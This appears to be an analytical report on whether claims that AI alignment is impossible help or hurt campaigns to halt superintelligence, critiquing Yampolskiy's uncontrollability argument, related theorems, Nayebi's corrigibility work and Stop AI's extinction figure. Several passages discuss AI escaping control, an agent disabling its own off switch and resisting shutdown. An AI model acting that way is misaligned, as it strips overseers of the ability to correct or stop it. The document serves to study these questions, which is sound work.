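# Whether Claiming That AI Alignment Is Impossible Helps or Hurts the Case for Halting AI

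## The claims, the demands and the audiences

Some campaigners, researchers and legislators want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They agree on the demand more than on the reason for it. Some argue that nobody could ever make such a system safe, while others argue only that nobody knows how to do it yet. A campaigner who has time to say only one sentence to a voter or senator has to choose between these claims. The first, if true, is a reason to ban the technology permanently, but a single safe system would disprove it. The second is easier to defend, but opponents can reply that researchers should get on with making the technology safe.

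Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want it to pursue. Control means keeping the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever goals it pursues. A superintelligence could be aligned but not controlled if it pursued exactly what people want and nobody had the power to switch it off. Usage varies. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the narrow "control problem" as how humans stay in control of a superintelligent system, and the wider one, which includes alignment, as how to make sure that the system turns out well for them. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related problems. Some require only that systems behave broadly as their operators intend, while one requires a guarantee that unaligned intelligences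 never come into existence. It is much easier to argue that such a guarantee is impossible than that broadly intended behavior is.

### What "impossible" can mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or just that "I can't see any way to do that". He adds that he had always meant the second, though the two sound alike in a speech. At least five different claims are in circulation, and people often confuse them.

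The strongest claim is the impossibility claim, which holds that nobody could reliably align or control any design of superintelligence, however long they worked at it. Yampolskiy is its best-known defender. The word "reliably" matters because a method can be reliable without being certain to work, so ruling out certainty does not establish the claim. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to precisely zero, but he thinks that the right choices can make them very small.

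The next claim is that nobody can verify in advance whether a system is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defends a version of this claim with Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Safe behaviour is such a property, so no universal safety checker can exist.

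That is a real limit, but it is much weaker than the claim that alignment is impossible. Engineers can try to build a program they know how to check, rather than judge arbitrary ones, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier may succeed with one fixed structure at one moment. He denies that any algorithm can tell, for systems in general, whether the certificate will still hold after the system has rewritten itself. Even if he is right, a system that nobody can certify may still be safe without anyone knowing it.

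The two claims are easy to confuse. Großmann (2026) mostly makes the verification claim, though his title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reads like the impossibility claim. He argues that nobody can give general guarantees for a complex system across open-ended conditions of use, and he adds evidence about the failures of training. But he accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and he describes the theorems he cites as worst-case results. A campaigner who quoted only the title would be claiming more than the paper supports.

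The competition claim is that alignment may be achievable with enough time and care, but that companies and countries racing each other will not take the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard comparison in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down.

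The unreadiness claim is that nobody can align or control a superintelligence now, and it leaves open whether somebody will later. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told US senators in a written statement that he and his colleagues hoped alignment was "solvable in principle" but that humanity was nowhere near solving it.

Last, the burden-of-proof claim is that development should wait because nobody has shown that the problem can be solved. Yampolskiy makes this claim too, in the same paper, where he says he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that control is possible even in principle.

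The unreadiness and burden-of-proof claims may be interchangeable for most campaign purposes, but they would take different evidence to answer. A convincing design for an aligned superintelligence would answer the burden-of-proof claim, while the unreadiness claim would hold until somebody built one and it worked. The Moon landing was in a similar position in 1965, when nobody had done it but engineers had good grounds for thinking they could.

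If the impossibility claim is true, both of these weaker claims are true as well, but they do not imply that alignment is impossible. For example, showing that today's methods fail does not prove that all methods will.

### What each demand rests on

The demands vary as much as the claims. The strictest is a permanent ban, which has no built-in condition for lifting it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one for superintelligence in a bill. Barrett (2026) reported the bill's September 2026 launch in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

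A conditional ban ends when stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably".

A pause is a temporary halt, either for a fixed time or until rules or institutions are in place. In a well-known example, the same institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes that request.

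The mildest demand is for tools that could slow AI development down if that becomes necessary. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their reason is close to the competition claim. In a passage reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. MIRI ultimately wants much more than such tools, but its *Briefing on Extinction Risk* (2024) proposes an "off-switch", a standing capacity to shut AI development down, which its staff hope will find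 broader near-term support than a full ban.

The table pairs each demand with the weakest claim that would support it.

| Demand | Weakest claim that supports it | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Impossibility, or no claim about alignment if there is another lasting reason | Catastrophic stakes, or a harm that remains even when alignment succeeds |
| Conditional ban | Unreadiness or burden of proof | High stakes, and a test for lifting the ban |
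| Pause | Unreadiness, of safety methods or of institutions | High stakes, and a use for the time |
| Tools for slowing down | Competition | A serious chance that a slowdown will become necessary |

The case for halting AI now does not depend on alignment being impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper gives reasons for thinking that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed" and says that this is enough to motivate the policy.

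A probability of catastrophe well below 100 percent can justify stopping. Let $p$ be the probability that building superintelligence in a given year ends in catastrophe, $V$ the value of a good outcome and $L$ the size of the loss in a bad one. Building has positive expected value only if $(1-p)V > pL$, or equivalently $p < V/(V+L)$. If the loss is nineteen times as large as the gain, the threshold is 5 percent, and the 10 percent chance of human extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable is twice that. Raising $p$ from 10 percent to 100 percent strengthens the case for stopping this year but doesn't change the conclusion.

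A permanent ban requires $p$ to stay above the threshold in every later year. The impossibility claim would ensure that. The unreadiness claim cannot, because research might lower $p$. The competition claim cannot either, because an enforceable worldwide ban would end the race. It is therefore a reason to start a halt but not to keep it forever.

The other way to argue for a permanent halt is to claim that $V$ is negative. If even a well-aligned superintelligence would leave the world worse off, no improvement in safety makes it worth building. The usual argument is that it would concentrate power. The full 2025 version of the MIRI agreement warns that superintelligence may do so heavily even if someone manages to align it. The Future of Life Institute lists disempowerment and losses of freedom, dignity and control among the concerns behind its statement, and several of those could apply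 to a perfectly obedient machine. These reasons may not be permanent, since better institutions might spread the power around and a later generation might care less about doing its own thinking. Campaigners who argue this way have to make a case about politics and values, and theorems about programs are little help with that.

The impossibility claim does not by itself lead to a ban. Großmann thinks alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient, and he recommends more resilient institutions and continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society. He criticises MIRI for wanting to stop development until somebody has solved alignment, because he doubts that anyone can solve it once and for all and fears that waiting will delay measures society already needs. An argument from his premise to a ban must also assume that unaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic and that governments can prevent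 it.

The claim that alignment is impossible does answer people who want to carry on. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. If his company came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. A sound impossibility argument would remove the last of these reasons. It would also weaken the first, since no state gains much by owning an AI that nobody can control. Saying only that alignment isn't ready yet is less effective here, because whoever solves it first would still gain an advantage. This is probably the best political reason to claim that alignment is impossible, but it works only on people who believe the claim.

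People who think alignment is impossible and people who think it is merely difficult can both support a conditional ban. The first group can expect that the conditions will never be met, while the second continues its research. But the wording of the condition matters. If legislators demanded a general algorithm that certifies every future version of a self-modifying system, and Gumbau Mezquita is right, the ban would in effect be permanent. Scientific consensus is a looser standard, and researchers could reach it without such an algorithm.

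### Who has to be convinced

Campaigners speak to three audiences, and a claim that persuades one may fail with another. The public mostly encounters claims as headlines or slogans, without the arguments behind them. Legislators need something they can write into law and defend against well-informed opponents. Some already talk about unreadiness and proof. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the labs to agree on a slower pace until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The five signatories, from New York, Illinois and California, did not suggest that this was impossible. In Congress, Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed the lab employees' request for tools, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible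 AI Innovation* (2026).

Researchers are the audience most likely to check the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines theorems that purport to show how hard it would be to shut down a malfunctioning AI agent, and concludes that they need substantial extra assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Legislators call researchers as expert witnesses and journalists ask them for comment, so their doubts may well reach the other two audiences.

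This report applies four tests to every case, from Yampolskiy's paper to the dispute over missile defence in the 1980s. The first is persuasion, meaning whether the claim makes an audience more likely to support a halt. The proper way to find out is an experiment in which otherwise similar people hear different claims. Signatures and poll majorities are weaker evidence because they record support for a demand but not the reason for it.

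Credibility loss is the trust a speaker loses with an audience that thinks the claim is overstated. It can vary by audience, since the same claim may cause none at a rally but a good deal before a committee that has called a computer scientist to testify.

Refutation risk is the chance that later results disprove a claim, or seem to, and weaken the policy that rested on it. In another passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible generalises over every approach that anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample is enough to falsify the claim. In politics, an apparent counterexample might be enough. A well-behaved model that is not a superintelligence proves nothing about superintelligence, but a company's lobbyists can still present it as a counterexample in a hearing. The unreadiness claim has a different weakness, because it may be true in one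 year and false ten years later. Long before then, some developer will probably announce that it is ready.

The last test is what the claim implies for technical safety work. Money for alignment research looks wasted if alignment is impossible, although Großmann still values the research for what it teaches about how models fail. The research looks essential if alignment is possible but not yet achieved, and Bourgon told the senators that a solution might take a large effort over several generations. But people who believe alignment will eventually succeed do not always trust a quick programme to achieve it. In MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, his colleagues doubt that even a well-funded crash effort could correctly identify an adequate solution, and they want superintelligence delayed for a long time.

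## Roman Yampolskiy's impossibility argument and its reception

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) is the most detailed academic case for the impossibility claim. The paper grew out of Yampolskiy's 2020 draft and is more than eighty pages long, with many pages filled with quotations from other writers. He argues that people can't stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He writes that nobody will find a safe design for a superintelligence because "no such design is possible".

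Yampolskiy considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting and improving itself, and he requires 100 percent certainty that it is safe and under control. Simpler systems can meet this standard, and he says a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and safe. But he argues that partial safety isn't enough when human extinction is at stake. Much of the paper depends on this standard, which no bridge or airliner would meet.

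### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control over AI and tries to show that none gives people both safety and control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

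Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Someone orders an AI to disobey. If it obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it isn't following the order either. He concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" proves that no agent can carry out every order that can be put into words. This is as true of a soldier, or of a tic-tac-toe program that takes typed commands, as of a superintelligence, so the paradox doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. It is also harmless. A car that responded to "Disobey!" with an error message, and stopped whenever a passenger asked it to, would be under control in every way that matters to the passenger.

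His case against delegated control is more substantial. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy argues that an AI serving this improved humanity would in effect be replacing us with strangers, who might even conclude that nobody should have children. That is a reasonable objection to this one proposal, but his general version of it is weaker. He says that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours to be of any use to us, but a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still be useful because she knows more medicine.

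Yampolskiy is right that people who delegate every decision have given up control, but this is nearly true by definition and doesn't make them unsafe. His own example of babies shows alignment without control, since they are not in charge but are much better off because far more intelligent adults look after them. Yampolskiy thinks this would be a bad arrangement for humanity. Many people would agree, but that is an argument about what is desirable rather than what is possible.

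That leaves implicit and aligned control, which are what most people would want from a car. Yampolskiy gives them only a few sentences, treating them as points between the two extremes where people trade some safety for some control and are guaranteed neither. He says that as systems become more capable, they become more autonomous and people lose control over them. He draws this as a pair of curves but doesn't derive them from a theorem or data. He then grants that somewhere along the curves a system could "still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", which is as much as most AI companies would ask for.

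### Rice's theorem

The appeal to Rice's theorem is harder to dismiss, because the theorem is proven and is about programs. To state it exactly, suppose all possible programs are numbered, and let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes, which is undefined on any input that makes the program run forever. Let $C$ be any set of functions that programs can compute. The empty set and the set of all such functions are the only choices of $C$ for which an algorithm can correctly decide, for every $e$, whether $\varphi_e$ belongs to $C$.

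Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved a version of this for AI in 2021, and Yampolskiy reproduces their proof. Suppose a procedure could always correctly determine whether a given program, run on given data, will harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we can write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ finishes, harms people. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program halts on any given input, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. So the procedure cannot exist, and neither can a containment system that depends on it to decide which programs to contain.

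Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. They also grant that computability theory cannot settle how a superintelligence would eventually behave. Yampolskiy himself notes that their proof covers only the case of arbitrary programs. Even in that case, it rules out only a perfect sorting of harmful programs from harmless ones. Blocking every program would still prevent harm, but a superintelligence that nobody ever runs is of little use.

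A better way round the theorem is to build only programs that somebody knows how to check. Take the software for a hospital pump that must never deliver more than 5 millilitres of a drug per hour. A regulator uses a checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a formal proof that the dose never exceeds 5. The checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that each step follows by a permitted rule, which is mechanical work and always comes to an end. Three manufacturers submit programs:

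- Pump A calculates a dose $x$ by a method that nobody understands, perhaps a neural network, and delivers $\min(x, 5)$. The proof is one line long, since $\min(x, 5) \le 5$ whatever $x$ is. The checker accepts it.
- Pump B delivers $x$ directly. As it happens $x$ never exceeds 5, but the manufacturer has no proof of this. The checker rejects a safe program.
- Pump C delivers 6 millilitres every 29 February. If the rules of proof are sound, no valid proof of a false statement exists, so the checker rejects pump C however clever its manufacturer is.

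There will always be safe programs like pump B, and some of them have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, anyone could decide whether a program was safe by searching through all possible proofs while also running the program on every input to see whether it ever exceeded the limit. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would contradict Rice's theorem. The checker does reject some safe pumps, but without ever approving an unsafe one.

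Yampolskiy accepts this reply in theory but argues that in practice the first general AI will not come from people who design for safety. He estimates that a top machine learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people while its safety workshop attracts perhaps 100, so safety-minded researchers have about a 1 percent chance of getting there first. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, their chance rises to about 9 percent, which leaves about a 91 percent chance that humanity faces what he calls an arbitrary AI.

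Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first such system, and even developers who neglect safety do not pick programs at random. More importantly, the argument now depends on a prediction about who is likely to build the system first, rather than on mathematics. Governments could change that outcome by forbidding anyone to run a system that has not passed a check, so what began as a proof of impossibility has become a case for regulation.

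Yampolskiy could give a better reply, which is that a superintelligence is not much like a drug pump. A safe dose is a number, but nobody has written down what it means for a business plan or a conversation to be harmless, and a proof would also have to describe the people and physical surroundings that the harm depends on. Capping the output doesn't help if a single persuasive paragraph can do harm. It is also possible that any superintelligence would be a program nobody can check. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, which developers train rather than write, and existing methods can prove very little about how such large networks will behave.

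These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a superintelligence safe, but they do not follow from Rice's theorem, and progress in verification could weaken them. Also, if nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove that a system is safe, nobody can prove that every possible system is unsafe.

### The Good Regulator Theorem

Yampolskiy draws on a theorem from control theory that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, usually quoted as the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate one.

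The theorem is narrower than its title. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response, and $Z = \psi(R, S)$ the resulting outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy $H(Z)$, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function $R = h(S)$, so it always gives the same response to the same state. This is because if two responses to one state led to different outcomes, always using the right one would lower the entropy, and if they led to the same outcome, the second response would add needless complexity.

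A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees counts as a model in this minimal sense, though it contains no theory of the weather. A regulator that always burned the house down would also count as optimal, because the theorem defines optimal regulation by how steady the outcomes are, regardless of whether they are good.

So people who want to control a superintelligence need a suitable response to each state that affects the outcome, but they may not need to understand the whole mind. Conant and Ashby did not address the hard question of whether people could respond well enough to something that was trying to outwit them. If designers instead align an AI by giving it the right goals, the AI is the regulator and has to model people. Yampolskiy objects that control must run from people to machines, which is true of control but not of alignment.

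He adds impossibility results from about a dozen other fields, including physics, economics and public choice theory. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Another result shows that a program that classifies people, such as by whether they are likely to repay a loan, cannot have the same false positive and false negative rates for every group and also be equally reliable in its predictions for each, unless it is perfect or the groups have identical base rates. Yampolskiy says that a solution to the control problem would imply that established results like these are wrong. That follows only if the solution must satisfy every condition at once. Countries still hold elections even though no voting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and some elections are run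 better than others.

### Theorems of 2025 and 2026

More recent impossibility results rest on more careful assumptions. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) study systems that, like the pump checker, can decline to answer. They call a system accurate if it is never wrong when it answers, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

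The simplest version of the proof concerns a system $A$ that predicts whether programs always halt. A program $G$ runs $A$ on $G$ itself, then loops forever if $A$ outputs "halts" and stops immediately if $A$ outputs anything else. An accurate $A$ can therefore never output "halts" for $G$, because $G$ would then loop forever. This means that $G$ does halt, and anyone who trusts $A$ can prove it by this reasoning, even though $A$ will never give that answer. Training a new version of $A$ on this case does not help, because the same construction produces a new $G$ for that version.

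Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to systems that answer with probabilities instead of certainties. They also cover programs with a time limit, which matters because real computers are finite and Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. For any limit $T$, some program has a short proof that it will not finish within $T$ steps, but an accurate, trusted system must answer "don't know" about that program unless the system itself runs for nearly $T$ steps.

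The result depends heavily on Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning, under which failure on one contrived program disqualifies a system. A machine could fail on $G$ and still outperform people at nearly everything, which is enough for superintelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and say that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible. They recommend no policy and say only that understanding the barriers is important because so much money is going into reliable human-level AI. Under the theorem, the pump regulator can keep accuracy and trust but has to give up on approving everything that deserves approval.

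In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University studies how much communication alignment would take. In his model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, try to agree on $M$ objectives in a world with $D$ possible states. They exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, their estimates of each objective differ by no more than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case they need on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, the number of steps can grow exponentially with $D$, which is enormous for most realistic tasks. In one example, two agents with the same initial beliefs and a single task would need more steps than there are atoms in the universe if they must be statistically indistinguishable from ideal reasoners.

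But Nayebi also proves that the agents do eventually agree. So he has shown that aligning an AI with all human values would take an infeasible amount of resources, even if everyone cooperates. He recommends choosing a few objectives and focusing on the situations where safety matters most.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) then proposes a target: agents that are corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. Each agent has five aims in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch within their reach, tell the truth, avoid large irreversible effects and, last, do the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a lapse in one of the other four. Nayebi proves that such an agent stays corrigible in a formal game, played over many rounds with incomplete information, in which a robot can disable its own off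 switch.

This theorem assumes an agent that already has these aims, and nobody has shown how to train a superintelligence to have them. An agent that is never quite certain it has satisfied its first priority might also never pursue the others. Nayebi's design tries to avoid this by evaluating the safety aims only one step ahead. He also proves that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will remain safe forever, so he recommends repeated audits over short periods instead of a universal safety filter. Campaigners who cite his barriers as proof that alignment is hopeless can expect critics to cite his other paper against them.

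*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) comes closer to what that campaigner wants. It calls alignment a logical contradiction and lists five "pillars of impossibility". One is that the set of safe policies has measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But a set of measure zero can still be easy to find deliberately, as the whole numbers are on the number line. Another is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. Such problems are believed to be intractable in the worst case, but many individual instances are easy, and an engineer can choose which instance to face.

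Some impossibility claims follow from their definitions alone, without a theorem. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. This definition is so strict that nobody has complete control even over a horse.

### The missing proof that the problem is solvable

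When the theorems fall short, Yampolskiy can still argue that the burden of proof is on those who believe AI can be controlled. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. He adds that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is at least theoretically possible could definitively disprove his findings.

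This is a sound reason for caution, and it may be the best argument in the paper. If a company proposes to do something that might kill everyone, it is fair to ask for evidence that it won't, and people can see this without understanding Rice's theorem. But Yampolskiy moves from the absence of a proof that control is possible to the conclusion that control is impossible. Early in the paper he writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". By the end he is certain that no safe design exists, and the arguments in between do not justify that certainty.

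Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, draws a more modest conclusion. He says researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so an early failure to solve alignment is weak evidence that it can't be done. He also thinks a real proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build one.

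Critics of the impossibility claim have tried to supply the missing existence proof informally. In one argument, an enormous table lists what a group of wise human advisers would do in every situation they could meet. A machine that followed the table would act exactly as they would, so if wise people could run the world acceptably, some possible machine could too. A shorter argument is that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including restraint, so it could choose to do nothing and harm nobody.

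Both arguments have some force against the claim that no safe design exists, but neither would help an engineer. The table would be far too large to build, and a machine that does nothing has none of the benefits that Yampolskiy includes in his definition of the problem. Sceptics also point out that safety has to last indefinitely while the world changes, and a fixed table may not account for those changes. A proof that a safe program exists also doesn't show how to recognise it. Someone who accepted both arguments could still believe that building a superintelligence in the next ten years would be a disaster.

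### Researchers and the wider public

In 2022, the paper drew attention from people who were already inclined to worry about AI. Von Wendt and Ellen summarised it, mostly in Yampolskiy's own words, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Their summary centred on the "Disobey!" paradox and the trade-off between control and safety, and covered the results from other fields in one paragraph.

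The leading comment accepted that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems but denied that the post proved anything about impossibility. The commenter thought the arguments were mainly about unusual meanings of words. The commenter also thought Yampolskiy had dealt poorly with two extreme kinds of control and had not supported his assertion that nothing in between could work. The commenter saw some good points in the post but wanted its definitive claims weakened to match their support.

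Linda Linsefors, who sent von Wendt and Ellen detailed feedback, thought the summary featured some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold the survey of other fields. She expected the post to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work and was not surprised that one comment had received more votes than the post.

This is little evidence, and Linsefors was criticising the summary more than the paper. But it is a fairly clear case of lost credibility. The commenter agreed that the danger was serious and objected only to the claim of proof, so a post arguing that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence would probably have been better received. The weak arguments were also Yampolskiy's own, since the paradox is the first step of his proof.

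Yampolskiy's claim has spread much more widely outside the field. He turned the argument into a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and has presented it on Lex Fridman's and Joe Rogan's podcasts. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* opens with the message that everyone should stop developing AI because nobody can safely control it. The article quotes the book's statement that no safe design exists and mentions that no researcher has proved control possible. It does not mention the paradox or either theorem, which the LessWrong commenter had found weak.

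The book calls catastrophe from AI an "almost guaranteed event", but when Courthouse News asked Yampolskiy how it would happen, he replied by email that catastrophe was very likely rather than guaranteed. His recommendations are also milder than the headline claim. In the 2022 paper he suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and investigating collections of powerful but narrow systems in place of a single general one. He also wants more money for safety research. Media attention on this scale suggests that the impossibility claim can get a public hearing, but download counts and news coverage don't show whether it persuades people to support a halt.

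## Stop AI and the claim of near-certain extinction

Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent, international ban on AI development, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. This goes further than Yampolskiy's limited moratoriums. The group used the impossibility claim to explain why its members would block the entrance to OpenAI's offices. They announced a sit-in for 21 October 2024 and promised to come back after each arrest until a court kept them in jail. They planned to plead necessity at trial, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm.

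Stop AI's press release gave a more than 99 percent chance that human extinction would result from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The group's reason was that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that kills us. Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers and a co-writer of the LessWrong summary of Yampolskiy's paper, published the release with his own comments in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). He called the step from a missing proof to near-certain extinction "a reasoning leap", and he was right. Yampolskiy makes a similar leap. On its own, a missing proof of safety supports only what Ellen calls a precautionary argument against building AGI.

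### The argument behind the figure

To fill the gap, Ellen relies on an argument he developed with the philosopher Forrest Landry. It concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without human workers. Its parts need conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals. Code and hardware vary from copy to copy, and the variants that bring about the conditions they need will spread. A control system would have to detect and correct all the harmful effects of this process on the surrounding world, and Landry and Ellen argue that no such system can correct enough of them. The machinery would therefore drift towards conditions in which humans cannot live, whatever goals its designers gave it.

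If that is right, solving alignment would not help, because the drift would eventually override even good goals. This is a more ambitious claim than Yampolskiy's. Ellen gives no date, but writes that failures would build up "at some unknown rate" and that over a long enough period the risk passes 99 percent.

Suppose that the machinery has a constant chance $h$ of causing extinction each year. The chance of extinction within $t$ years is $1-(1-h)^t$, which approaches 1 as $t$ grows, however small $h$ is. At 1 percent a year, the total risk passes 99 percent after about 460 years, and at 0.1 percent, after about 4,600. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, because people or machines learn from failures, the total never reaches 2 percent. So the argument works only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too fast, and only the claim about the limits of control could establish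 that. Someone who reads "greater than 99%" in a press release is also unlikely to be thinking of a period of centuries.

Ellen criticised other parts of the release too. His colleague had written that AI experts put the chance of extinction at 14 to 30 percent, and Ellen pointed out that this range combined incompatible figures from two surveys, one with a self-selected sample. Oscar Sykes, a commenter, added that the median in the larger survey was 5 percent. The release also said that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking doors, but Ellen hoped only to be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention.

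On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI post, readers voted his post down to minus 13. A user called titotal replied that people would see only the figure, in bold red type, and could then check and find that only a fringe minority believed it, even among those concerned about AI. That reply reached plus 121, and Ellen broadly agreed with it. Another commenter doubted that the public checks what experts think, and argued that climate groups had succeeded despite warning of extinction with little scientific support. Others disputed whether those groups had warned of extinction. The votes show a loss of credibility among people who follow AI safety, but not what a passer-by in San Francisco would have thought.

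### The dispute over the word "proof"

The LessWrong discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* was harsher. One commenter respected the protesters but asked them not to tie the group to the 99 percent figure, because even natural supporters would have to say they disagreed with it. The sharpest critic said the community regarded Ellen's core arguments as crankery. They listed apparent warning signs, including a claimed mathematical proof without formal mathematics, appeals to Gödel's theorem, Galois theory and Rice's theorem, and a text laid out like a poem. They also quoted Paul Christiano, who had read some of the work and thought the scientific community would probably agree.

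Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. He said Landry had reasoned in a formal notation of his own, and the two had switched from "proof" to "formal reasoning" because readers took "proof" to mean a mathematical one. He said the short lines were meant to make each claim easier to check, and the comparisons to Gödel and Galois were meant only to show mathematicians what kind of reasoning to expect. The critic accepted this last point for the sake of argument but couldn't verify it because the archived pages wouldn't load properly.

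Neither the layout nor Christiano's opinion affects whether the argument is sound, though his opinion is useful evidence of how researchers will react. Ellen objected to judging work by the standing of its critics, but he also appealed to standing when he asked why Anders Sandberg, an established researcher, would be working with Landry if Landry were a crank.

The word "proof" is partly a matter of presentation. The critic called its nonstandard use "a strong negative signal", though such a signal can be misleading. The more serious complaint, which the new phrase does not answer, was that Landry's argument is hard to follow. Understanding it on his own terms might require reading his 517-page book on metaphysics. The critic looked through a 134-page version without making sense of it, then read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them fairly coherent but far too confident. Outsiders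 have very little reason to believe the conclusion of an argument that almost nobody can check.

Ellen acknowledged that researchers could not be expected to verify Landry's notation. Somebody had to translate the reasoning into familiar terms, he said, and few people were both willing and able to. He compared the situation to the CAP theorem, under which a database spread over several computers cannot guarantee all three of consistent answers, a response to every request, and tolerance of broken connections between the machines. Computer scientists resisted that result before accepting it, so the comparison is a fair reminder that unwelcome impossibility results can be true. But the CAP theorem has a short proof that any specialist can read, and Landry and Sandberg were still working on a mathematical model. The critic expected them to prove something like Rice's theorem, correct but based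 on premises too strong to be very informative about real AI.

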